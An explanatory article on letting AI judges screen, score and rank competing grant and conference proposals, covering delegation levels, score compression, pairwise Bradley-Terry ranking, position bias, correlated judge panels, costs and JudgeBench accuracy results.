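# Letting AI choose among competing human technical proposals

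## What does it mean to let an AI choose among human proposals?

Research funders, scientific conferences, innovation contests and government programmes receive more proposals than they can support. They usually choose among them by peer review, in which people who know the field read the proposals, score them and argue about the scores. In the past few years, some have begun to give parts of this work to large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. An AI judge is an LLM that scores, compares, accepts or rejects work produced by others. A proposal here is any written technical plan, solution, bid or paper that competes with others for money, time, space or adoption.

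The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, runs a yearly call for biomedical research that funds fewer than one in twenty applicants. In 2025 it received 714 proposals and funded 34 of them with up to one million euros each, according to the foundation's *34 biomedical research projects with potential social impact receive 26 million* (2025). In 2026 it funded 32 of 800, as Alves (2026) reported in *Fundação la Caixa seleciona 20 projetos portugueses de investigação e inovação*.

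An AI could make any of the decisions that fall between the application deadline and the announcement of results. Some come before full review, such as whether an application is complete and eligible, whether it duplicates another, which experts should read it, and whether it is too weak to justify a full review. Others are about merit, such as what score a proposal deserves on each criterion, whether it is better than another proposal, and which proposal ranks 34th and which ranks 35th and gets no funding. The foundation assigns three outside experts to each proposal under full review, so 714 proposals would require 2,142 expert readings if none were screened out first.

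Funders have so far kept AI mostly to the early questions on that list. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook based on two years of work with 13 research funders, describes the typical uses as eligibility checks, similarity checks and matching reviewers to proposals. It suggests that the old division of labour, in which staff handle administration and peers assess content, might still mark the limit of legitimate use. The disputed cases are those in which a model judges the content.

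### Why organisations are tempted

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, received 24,172 applications in 2025–26, 35% more than the 17,925 it received in 2019–20, according to its latest official statistics. UKRI (2025) had earlier reported a larger increase, with the number of applications it assessed doubling between 2017–18 and 2024–25, and Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* put the rise in applications at more than 80% in seven years. UKRI has since removed programmes it manages for other bodies from its totals, and it now advises against comparisons that start before 2019–20.

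In the revised series, the number of applications UKRI assessed fell by about 30% in the latest year, to 19,082. Applicants' chances did not improve, because UKRI paused some funding opportunities and committed less money up front. It funded 19% of the applications it assessed, down from 27% two years earlier.

The jump is sharper in theoretical computer science. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. In November 2026, its public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members, so each would read about 17 papers if every paper had a single reader. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* blames AI tools that let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, perhaps many more without new rules,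 and had capped each author at five papers. *Explaining the New Policies* also reports that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 a year before.

It is harder to establish how much of the growth comes from AI. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reported that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and 2025. The timing suggests that AI contributed but does not prove it. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, express a similar reservation about conference papers, though they find the evidence that AI contributed compelling. They also argue that human checking cannot keep up with machine-assisted writing, so reviewing will have to use AI too.

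An organisation with too many proposals has other options. STOC chose the cap on papers and required authors to explain their work in a video. UKRI wants to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031 and has announced eight measures from October 2026. These include having its own staff reject some proposals early and making wider use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another. Only one of the eight uses AI for assessment, and it starts with a trial on past applications.

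### Degrees of delegation

"Letting the AI choose" covers arrangements that have little in common. Aviation has long graded such arrangements. SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, reproduces a scale that starts with a computer that offers no help. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests many ways to do a task, ranks them, recommends one, and carries out its recommendation if a person approves. Jayaram and colleagues propose four roles for AI in peer review, from a tool for authors to full automation, modeled on the levels used for self-driving cars. Five degrees are enough for a call like la Caixa's.

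In the lightest form, the AI only comments on proposals. Each expert gets the proposal with the AI's notes on possible problems, such as a missing control group or a budget that does not add up. The expert still reads the whole proposal and gives every score, and the panel makes every choice. STOC's 2027 rules take this approach. Reviewers may use LLMs if the authors consent, but they remain responsible for all reviews and decisions.

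In the next arrangement, the three experts read and score the proposals as before, and the AI adds a fourth score. People still see every proposal, and they can also see where the AI's scores differ from their own. If the fourth score goes into a plain average, the AI has a quarter of the vote. If the experts see it before they have settled on their own scores, it may have more influence than that. Stanford Impact Labs, a university programme that funds work on social problems, tried a version of this in which the AI produced a whole ranking. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how staff ran their usual process and showed the AI's reports to the decision makers only before the final shortlist. Humans still review all the proposals there.

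The third degree is triage with a human check. Triage removes weak proposals before full review. The AI marks the proposals it would drop, and a person looks at them before they are rejected. At la Caixa, for example, a marked proposal is rejected only if two human reviewers agree. The checkers see the marked proposals, and the expert panel sees the rest. Without the check, the AI makes the final decision on every proposal it removes, even if a human panel later picks all the winners.

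At the fourth degree, the AI recommends and a person approves. The AI delivers a list of 34 proposals, usually with a rationale, meaning written reasons that don't necessarily describe how the model reached its result. A programme officer reads the list and signs it, or overrides it by swapping a proposal in or out. The officer formally makes every decision, but how much he or she really decides depends on how much he or she reads. An officer with one afternoon for the job will not have examined the 680 proposals that the AI left off.

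Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself, matters most here. For example, a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign, or an officer approves an unworkable experiment because the AI recommends it, though they would have noticed the problem without a recommendation. The AI can thus gain selection authority, the power to decide which proposals go forward, without any change in the rules.

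The last option is to let the AI make the final decision, so that its list is the result. People write the criteria beforehand and may audit a sample or hear appeals later, but nobody checks individual cases before the decision letters go out. Jayaram and colleagues ask whether conference organisers would accept this if AI tools proved better than humans at reviewing, and note that such decisions affect authors' careers.

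Funders often use coarser terms. As Newman-Griffis and colleagues define them, a human "in the loop" actively judges and intervenes, a human "on the loop" supervises without taking part in the decision, and with humans "out of the loop" the system runs alone and people use what it produces. The phrase "human in the loop" can therefore describe both an expert who reads every page and an officer who signs a list. It helps to ask, for each decision, what the person saw before making it. A single funding call may well automate the eligibility check completely but let the AI only comment on scientific merit.

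### What would make the choice right

One standard is correctness that somebody can check, such as whether a proof has a gap or a program passes its tests. Jayaram and colleagues tested their tool on papers from SPOT, a collection of manuscripts with verified mistakes that led to corrections or retractions. With such a collection, one can count how many of the known errors a model finds. The researchers did not use their tool to rank papers or give subjective assessments, which makes sense because a paper can be free of errors and still interest no one. Checking can remove the flawed papers from STOC's 1,665, but it can't determine which of the correct ones deserve a talk.

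For grants, the usual standard for judging an AI is agreement with experts, partly because funders already have the experts' decisions on file. UKRI's trial will compare an AI's conclusions about past applications with the funder's actual decisions. Stanford Impact Labs concedes that there is no objective benchmark for the right shortlist, and used four years of its own funding decisions instead. The weakness of this standard is that it counts the AI as wrong when it picks a good project that the humans missed.

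Researchers often express this kind of agreement as a rank correlation (Spearman's rho), a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings match. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed ones give -1, and 0 means no relation. When there are no ties, the formula is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of proposals and d is the gap between a proposal's places in the two rankings. Suppose a panel ranks five proposals A, B, C, D, E and the AI ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four proposals have moved by one place, so the sum of d² is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. That looks like strong agreement. But if there is money for only one project, the panel funds A and the AI funds B.

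Any such figure should also be compared with inter-reviewer agreement, which is how closely human reviewers of the same proposals agree with each other. If two panels each pick 20 winners from the same 100 proposals, they would share about four by chance. If they share ten, they are doing much better than chance, but half of each panel's winners would still have lost in front of the other panel. An AI that matched one panel on ten winners would fall well short of a perfect score, but it would agree with that panel as closely as the second panel did. In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent roughly 10% of its submissions to two independent committees, whose decisions often differed. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) uses the result as a benchmark for an AI reviewer.

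The remaining standard is what the chosen projects later produced. This is closest to what a funder wants, but the evidence is slow to arrive and incomplete. UKRI routinely collects outputs from its research council awards for at least five years after they end. On average, 30% of its awards between 2017–18 and 2023–24 led to further funding, and 7% reported intellectual property such as a patent. Both measures are weak evidence of whether the science was good. Newman-Griffis and colleagues add that the effects of research on society tend to come from many projects together, depend on the people who use the results, and sometimes occur through researchers' careers, where no database records them. The worst gap is that UKRI collects outputs on the awards it made, so its records cannot show what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

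These standards can conflict on the same proposal. Suppose an applicant proposes an odd method and makes a statistical error. A checker marks the error and the panel finds the idea far-fetched, but ten years later the method is widely used. Newman-Griffis and colleagues warn that models trained on a funder's past projects are likely to work badly on radically new ideas, so a model trained to copy past panels would probably give the proposal the same verdict as the panel.

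A grant proposal has no agreed correct score because reviewers have to guess how the work will turn out, and they disagree about what would count as a good outcome. Stanford Impact Labs found that its reviewers inevitably read the same scoring guide differently. Funders also change how much each criterion counts. UKRI is trying out a method that balances excellence against the strategic aims of each call, so the same proposal could win in one call and lose in another without either score being wrong.

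### Two ways to be wrong

Once an organisation has picked a standard, it can count errors. A false rejection turns down a proposal that should have gone forward, and a false acceptance passes one that should not have. Suppose that 100 of la Caixa's 714 proposals deserve a full review, and that an AI filter with no human check removes 300 proposals, including 10 of those 100. The filter has then made 10 false rejections. It has also made 324 false acceptances, because only 90 of the 414 proposals it passed deserve a full review.

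The second number, for false acceptances, is far larger but probably matters less. Each false acceptance takes up three expert readings, and the panel can turn the proposal down later. A false rejection ends an applicant's chances, and nobody is likely to notice the mistake because no expert reads the proposal. That is the argument for setting a filter to remove only the clearest failures.

The balance changes at the last stage, where the number of places is fixed. If there is one right set of 34 projects, every wrong project selected takes the place of a right one, so the two kinds of error occur in equal numbers.

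A single accuracy figure does not show all this. An AI that rejected all 714 proposals would match the foundation's decisions on 680 of them (95%) but would find no projects to fund.

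## How does an AI turn a set of proposals into a ranking?

An LLM can judge proposals one at a time or two at a time. In scoring, it reads a single proposal against the criteria and returns a number, and the organisation sorts the proposals by score. In pairwise comparison, it reads two proposals and picks the better one, and a formula turns many of these results into a ranking. Scoring takes far fewer readings, but the scores need some processing before they are useful.

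### Scoring one proposal at a time

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had language models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. They gave each model the funder's published assessment criteria as standing instructions, then two sections of one application, and asked for a score. Human reviewers had already scored the same applications from 1 to 6.

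Their best model was Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model that runs on a funder's own computers. Its scores were high and hardly varied. In one funding call with 752 applications, its average score was 4.86, against 4.09 for the reviewers. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 0.25 for the model and 0.83 for the reviewers.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* that scores bunch this way because a model that sees one text has nothing to compare it with, and most texts look strong on their own. They add that the scale has a ceiling and only a few steps, so texts of different quality get the same whole number. They had 12 models rate pairs of chatbot answers, one answer at a time, from 1 to 5. Llama 70B, one of the better models in the test, gave both answers the same score in more than 40% of pairs.

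A longer scoring scale helps less than one would expect. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models score about 15,400 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The models used at most 37 of the 101 possible values and put between 75% and 99.6% of their scores on multiples of five. By the researchers' measure, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 equally used levels, and a 1–5 scale to three or four. The resulting ties matter when they fall at the funding line, because an automated system will often break them at random.

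Scoring each proposal several times and averaging the results recovers some of the detail that whole-number scores lose. An LLM chooses its output partly at random from the likely options, so a proposal that falls between 4 and 5 will sometimes get one and sometimes the other. If five runs give 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the average of 4.2 puts the proposal slightly above one that got five 4s. Thelwall and Mohammadi's *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) found that the average of five scores agreed better with expert rankings than a single score did in all 16 contexts tested. An organisation that can read the model's internal probabilities needs only one run. If the model gives a 4 a probability of 80% and a 5 a probability of 20%, the expected score is 4.2.

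Repeating an identical question tends to produce the same answer, though, so Thelwall and colleagues also varied the wording. They combined five wordings of the request with two versions of the instructions, which gave ten scores per application. Wording can have a large effect on scores. In an earlier study, *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), Thelwall used the same model, Gemma, to grade 2,780 journal articles. With one wording, the model gave 2,643 of them the same grade, while wordings that allowed fractional grades produced 14 to 18 different values. The best wordings for Gemma were nearly the worst for a ChatGPT model. Averaging over several wordings makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

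The scores can still be inaccurate even when the ranking is right. Thelwall gives an example in which four articles deserve 4, 3, 2 and 1 stars but receive average scores of 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. Only one of the scores is correct, but the order is perfect. Sandström and Thelwall scored Swedish grant proposals from the 1990s in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). They call such scores "essentially mostly wrong" but still find the rankings often useful.

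A pass mark borrowed from human reviewers would therefore work badly on an AI's scores. If the scores in the 752-application call followed a bell curve, a pass mark of 4.5 would let through about 30% of applications on the reviewers' scores and more than 90% on Gemma's. The choice of scale also affects the scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, kept the model, texts and criteria the same and changed only the range of numbers. Of the resulting scores, 14.2% differed from those on a 0–5 scale by more than 10 points out of 100.

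Errors that shift or compress all the scores in the same way don't change the ranking, but errors that affect some proposals more than others can. When most of the proposals score within half a point of each other, even a small error of this kind can move a proposal many places.

### Comparing two at a time

An AI can rank proposals by comparing them in pairs, which removes the need for a common scale. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, used this method to rank past requests for time on neutron-scattering instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. They gave the model two proposals at a time and asked it to summarise both, compare them, explain which was better, and then name a winner or a tie. An LLM writes its answer in order, so a verdict that comes last can draw on the comparison before it. The researchers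 ran all N(N − 1)/2 pairs in a pool of N proposals.

The simplest way to turn the results into a ranking is to count wins, but this is unfair if some proposals faced stronger opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, corrects for the opposition. It gives each proposal i a positive strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A proposal twice as strong as its rival should thus win two comparisons out of three.

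The best strengths are the ones that make the observed results most probable. The probability of the whole record, called the likelihood, is a product with one factor for each comparison:

L = product over all pairs of P(i beats j)^(wins of i over j) × P(j beats i)^(wins of j over i)

To find the maximum, one takes the logarithm of L and sets its slope with respect to each strength to zero. The result, for every proposal i, is

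w_i = sum over j of n_ij × s_i / (s_i + s_j)

where w_i is the number of comparisons that i won and n_ij is the number of times i met j. The right-hand side is the number of wins the model expects, so the likelihood is highest when every proposal's expected wins equal its actual wins. Each strength depends on all the others, so one solves the equations by repetition, starting from equal strengths and applying this update:

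new s_i = w_i / (sum over j of n_ij / (s_i + s_j))

After each round, Ding and colleagues rescale the strengths to add up to 1, and they stop when the values no longer change. They count a tie as half a win for each side.

Suppose an AI judge compares three proposals ten times per pair. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 6–4, and A beats C 8–2, so A has 15 wins, B has 9 and C has 6. Each strength starts at 1/3, so any two add up to 2/3. The sum in the update is then 10/(2/3) + 10/(2/3) = 30 for every proposal, and the new strengths are 15/30, 9/30 and 6/30, or 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. In the second round, A's sum is 10/0.80 + 10/0.70, or about 26.8, which gives A a strength of 0.56 before rescaling. The strengths settle near 0.60, 0.25 and 0.16 (they add up to 1 before rounding).

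| Comparison | Judge's results | Predicted from the final strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 71% |
| B beats C | 60% | 61% |
| A beats C | 80% | 79% |

The final strengths make this record about 19 times as probable as equal strengths would.

### What the strengths leave out

A strength of 0.60 means that this judge should prefer A to B about 71% of the time. It doesn't measure whether A is a good proposal, since all three could be hopeless and produce the same numbers. Adding a fourth proposal would lower all three strengths.

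The strengths also reflect any flaws in the judge. If the judge consistently prefers fashionable vocabulary and A has the most of it, A still gets its 15 wins. More comparisons would make the strengths more precise but not more correct. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges of chatbot answers and found two that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but clearly favoured one position on the page. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Ding and colleagues used.

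A ranking can also hide contradictions in a judge's preferences. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of strengths fits such a loop, but the Bradley-Terry model still returns a ranking. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore count the share of all triples that form loops in *Who can we trust?*. This check takes little computation, and a high share suggests that the judge has no consistent order to recover.

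### Why each pair should run in both orders

Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and measured position bias as the difference between 50% and the share of wins that went to one position. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 12.5 percentage points. Ding and colleagues describe one comparison per pair and no swapping of the order, so position bias could have affected their ranking.

Gondara and colleagues show how large position bias can get. They ran small tournaments among chatbot answers in which the first answer on the list always took the first position. One model, Nemotron, picked the first of four answers in 67.5% of cases, compared with about 25% for a judge with no position bias. DeepSeek picked the last answer in 44.6% of cases. Nemotron often picked a winner even when both answers were identical.

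The remedy is to run each pair twice and average:

p′ = ½ × (p_ij + (1 − p_ji))

An AI judge's preference between two proposals can depend on which one it sees first. Averaging a proposal's win rates in the two positions corrects for this. If proposal A wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, its corrected win rate is 60%. If the judge compares the pair only once in each order and picks a different proposal each time, the result can count as a tie.

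Judging each pair a second time with the order swapped doubles the cost, and some judges hardly need it. Norman and colleagues measured an order bias of less than one percentage point in four models, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports none in the 2026 LLMs it tested. But GPT-5.4, which also came out in 2026, had a bias of about eight percentage points in Norman and colleagues' test. At these prices, it is easier to swap the order every time than to test whether a particular judge needs it.

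### What it costs, and how to do less

Fifty proposals form 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs. Ding and colleagues put the cost of one AI comparison at $0.0046, so comparing every pair costs $5.64, or $11.27 if each pair is compared in both orders. They put the cost of one human review at $54.90, assuming it takes an hour of an engineering professor's time. Three reviews per proposal would mean 150 reviews and cost $8,235, more than 700 times as much as the AI ranking that uses both orders.

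The ratio somewhat overstates how much cheaper the AI is. The Oak Ridge proposals were only two pages long, and longer ones cost more to process. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a cheap model, though even at 17 times the price, the 1,225 comparisons would cost less than $100. A larger expense left out of the ratio is the staff time needed to prepare files, check the output and answer complaints. Many reviewers are also unpaid, so a funder that stopped using them would save less than $8,235 of its own money.

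The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of proposals. La Caixa's 714 proposals make 254,541 pairs, which would cost about $1,170 to compare at the Oak Ridge price. For a conference with thousands of papers, comparing every pair is expensive and unnecessary. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) ranked 1,000 conference papers with 20,000 random comparisons, about 4% of all pairs, for around $120. The first few comparisons per paper gave most of the benefit. With five per paper, an accepted paper ranked above a rejected one 65% of the time, and with 40 it did so 71% of the time.

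Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Replication to Redesign* that comparing less than 2% of pairs was enough for a good ranking of 7,158 papers. With only about 1,000 comparisons, their ranking was close to random, as expected when 1,000 comparisons can cover at most 2,000 papers. A good ranking depends on how many others each proposal is compared with, so the percentage is a poor guide for small pools. For 50 proposals, 2% of pairs is about 24 comparisons, or roughly one per proposal, which is too few for any formula to produce a ranking.

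The Bradley-Terry model is also mainly useful when the judge compares only a sample of the pairs. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), Liusie and colleagues found in 2024 that the model almost exactly matched counting wins when the judge had seen every pair, and did slightly better when the judge had seen only some. The sampled pairs must link the whole pool of proposals, because the model cannot place two groups on one scale if no chain of comparisons connects them. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) check that the pairs are linked in this way. They mix pairs on similar topics, which call for finer judgements, with random pairs that cross between fields.

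### Panels of AI judges

An organisation can also use several models and combine their verdicts. The plain method is to average the models' preferences for each pair and fit one set of strengths. Qian and colleagues instead give each judge k a noise parameter σ_k, and estimate it together with the strengths:

P_k(i beats j) = s_i^(1/σ_k) / (s_i^(1/σ_k) + s_j^(1/σ_k))

The larger a judge's σ_k, the closer its expected verdicts are to 50–50. In the example above, a judge with σ = 1 is expected to prefer A to B 71% of the time, and one with σ = 3 only 57%. A noisy judge's verdicts therefore have less influence on the ranking. Weighting judges this way beat plain averaging in the researchers' tests on machine-written text, and it needs no human labels. But it gives more influence to consistent judges, who may be making the same mistake each time.

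Panels offer less protection than their size suggests, because models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label how pairs of sentences relate, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2. The best single model matched or beat the whole panel, and cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5, and this held even when all ten agreed. A funder should not read a unanimous AI panel as ten separate opinions.

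One model can also fill several roles. Zhang and colleagues had three copies of a model review each paper and a fourth combine the reviews into a rating. Most ratings were still 6 or 7 out of 10.

### Where the line falls

A ranking becomes a decision only when somebody sets a cutoff. For grants, the budget usually determines it, as with la Caixa's 34 awards. Zheng and colleagues' system for conference papers accepts every paper above a rank that people set beforehand. In triage, the cutoff is near the bottom, and whether people choose to remove the last 10% or the last 40% matters more than the AI's ranking.

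A cut-off by rank fills all 34 places even if only 20 of the proposals deserve money. Pairwise strengths don't reveal the problem, because they only compare proposals with one another. A funder that wants a minimum standard needs somebody to read the lowest-ranked winners and judge whether they are worth funding.

It also helps to separate the ranking from the decision about where to set the funding cutoff. UKRI's panels rank applications without knowing the cutoff, as Thelwall and colleagues describe, which makes it harder for a panel member to move a favourite just above it. If staff can reword the prompts and rerun an AI ranking until a favourite gets in, they would need a similar safeguard, such as fixing the prompts and the number of places before the first run.

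The ranking is least reliable near the funding cutoff, where neighbouring proposals have almost equal strengths. If there were money for two of the three proposals in the example, B would be funded over C because it won six of their ten comparisons and had one more win against A than C did. A judge that tossed a coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 6–4 about three times out of four.

Epstein and colleagues propose using the AI's ranking only to find this uncertain zone. Papers near the expected cut-off would get an extra human reviewer, and people would make every decision without seeing the AI's ranking. For a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 spare reviews, they estimate that this would improve about 24 decisions compared with handing out the spare reviews at random.

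## How often is an AI judge right when the answer can be checked?

An AI judge can rank proposals precisely and still put the wrong one first. The cleanest way to measure its errors is to give it candidates already known to be right or wrong. On the best-known test of this kind, in which the judge sees one right answer and one wrong one, the strongest models of 2026 pick the right one about 95% of the time. Results are much worse on tasks closer to grant review. When researchers planted defects in real proposals, a small AI model missed almost four out of five of them.

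### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions with known answers: 154 pairs on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program checked the answers. The researchers kept the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers come from the same model and look alike, so a judge can learn little from their style.

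One question asks for the capacity of a noisy communication channel, which is 0.5 bits. The wrong answer, about 0.79 bits, uses the correct formula and tidy algebra but treats the power of the channel's output as the power of the signal alone. A judge has to notice that the output also contains noise.

Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. It got credit only if it picked the right answer both times, or picked it once and called a tie once. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, rather than the 50% or so it could otherwise score, and a judge that picks one of the two answers at random each time scores 25%.

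Under this rule, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9%. Several models that other researchers had trained specifically as judges scored below 40%. People still cite these outdated results as evidence that AI judges barely beat guessing.

Norman and colleagues ran 21 models on the same pairs in spring 2026, and Subramanian tested newer models that autumn (*To Jev or Not to Jev*, 2026). Both used more lenient scoring rules. Norman and colleagues took one verdict per pair, and Subramanian averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders before picking a winner.

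| Judge | Scoring rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right in both orders | 56.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Right in both orders | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | One verdict per pair | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | One verdict per pair | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One verdict per pair | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One verdict per pair | 96.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Average of both orders | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | Average of both orders | 84.4% |
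| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Average of both orders | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | Average of both orders | 94.7% |

GPT-4o scored ten points higher in the second study than in the first, probably in large part because the second study used an easier rule. Scores can therefore be compared only if they use the same rule. The strict rule would still lower many of the 2026 scores. In a separate test by Norman and colleagues, the median judge changed its verdict on 17% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the two answers changed.

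AI judges are right much more often when they can reason before giving a verdict. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by almost nine points. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough for a laptop, from 65.6% to 84.0%, though each verdict then took about two minutes. An organisation that turns reasoning off to save money may get a much less accurate judge.

Scores near 95% probably overstate the best models' accuracy somewhat, because the pairs contain mistakes that a 2024 model made, and the questions and answers have been public for about two years. Pairs from a stronger model are harder to judge. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers, its score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

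Newer benchmarks also give less favorable results. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if an AI agent used software tools correctly. On its hard tasks, judges that could not see the correct record agreed with it only 77% to 82% of the time, and stronger judges did little better than weak ones. *RankJudge* (2026), which uses pairs of longer conversations, ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first but Claude Opus 4.7 below Gemma 4 31B, a much cheaper open model, so a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it judges.

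### Grading without an answer key

A judge often fails on questions it could not have answered itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, most of them on business and finance. Three analysts labelled each answer correct or incorrect, with an expert's solution available. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear majority. They then asked five of the models to grade the remaining answers and compared the grades with the analysts' labels.

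They measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o reached 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on those it got wrong. For Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, the figures were 0.48 and 0.07. Yi 1.5 34B was an exception and graded both groups about equally badly.

Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person closed most of the gap. On the questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its agreement rose from 0.21 to 0.67. Using its own answer as the reference raised agreement only to 0.24, which is unsurprising because that answer was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also found that a small model with good human-written references could outperform GPT-4o with AI-written ones.

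Tan and colleagues had found a similar link between solving and judging. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The two abilities differed more in programming, where finding a bug in somebody else's program can be harder than writing a working one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the programming problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly.

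A strong model's answer can also serve as the reference. Subramanian gave reference answers from GPT-5.6 to 14 "decision models", cheap models that return a probability without writing any text, and 11 of them then scored above 90% on JudgeBench. Giving a judge the correct answer does not always help, though. In *AgentJudgeBench*, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5, perhaps because the models penalised valid solutions that looked different from it.

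An organisation choosing among proposals seldom has a reference solution, because contests offer prizes for unsolved problems and funders pay for experiments whose results are unknown. Experts can still write reference answers for parts of the evaluation, such as which statistical test suits a given design or what a piece of equipment really costs. To judge the novel part of a proposal, the AI has to rely on its own ability to solve the problem.

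### Why ranking models is easier than picking a winner

Weak judges can still produce good rankings in some settings. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had 10 to 27 AI models answer the questions in each of five benchmarks with known answers. A judge that never saw the correct answers compared the models' answers in pairs. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to rank the AI models from these comparisons, then compared that ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

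Even with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as the judge, the two rankings had a rank correlation above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks, and only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of questions about obscure facts that the judge mostly couldn't answer itself. There, 20% of pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 38.2% when the same judge marked each answer as right or wrong.

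This worked even though almost 60% of the comparisons were between two right answers or two wrong ones, because the judge's errors mostly averaged out. If model A is better than model B and the judge picks A's answer on 55% of questions, one question is barely better than a coin toss for telling which model is better, but over 500 questions A should win about 275 times, give or take 11. A will therefore come out ahead almost 99% of the time.

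In a funding call, the AI judges each applicant on a single proposal. If it misunderstands the proposal's method, it will repeat that mistake in all 49 comparisons with the other proposals. Good results from ranking many-question exams are therefore weak evidence that an AI can find the best of 50 proposals. They would be more relevant to ranking universities or research groups by hundreds of their proposals.

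The same problem affects the way people test judges. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts tend to get good answers and others bad ones, and a judge that recognises this looks accurate overall, but recognising it doesn't help the judge choose among four answers to one prompt. Choosing the highest-scored answer captured just 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick.

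Many of the answers had also received tied scores. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%. A funder that wants to know whether an AI can pick winners should therefore test it on proposals from a single past call, because a correlation across several years and programmes may mostly reflect differences between the calls.

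Strong models can be good at picking a winner when the question has a definite answer. Subramanian had judges rank 16 answers to each of 180 such questions. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked a correct answer first in 94.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 with reasoning did so in 91.2%, but GPT-5.6 without reasoning did so in only 74.4%. This is easier than finding one winner among 16 contest entries, because several of the 16 answers could be correct.

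### Judges that pass too much

When an AI judge accepts or rejects each candidate separately, it has two success rates. Sensitivity is the share of good candidates it accepts, and specificity is the share of bad candidates it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

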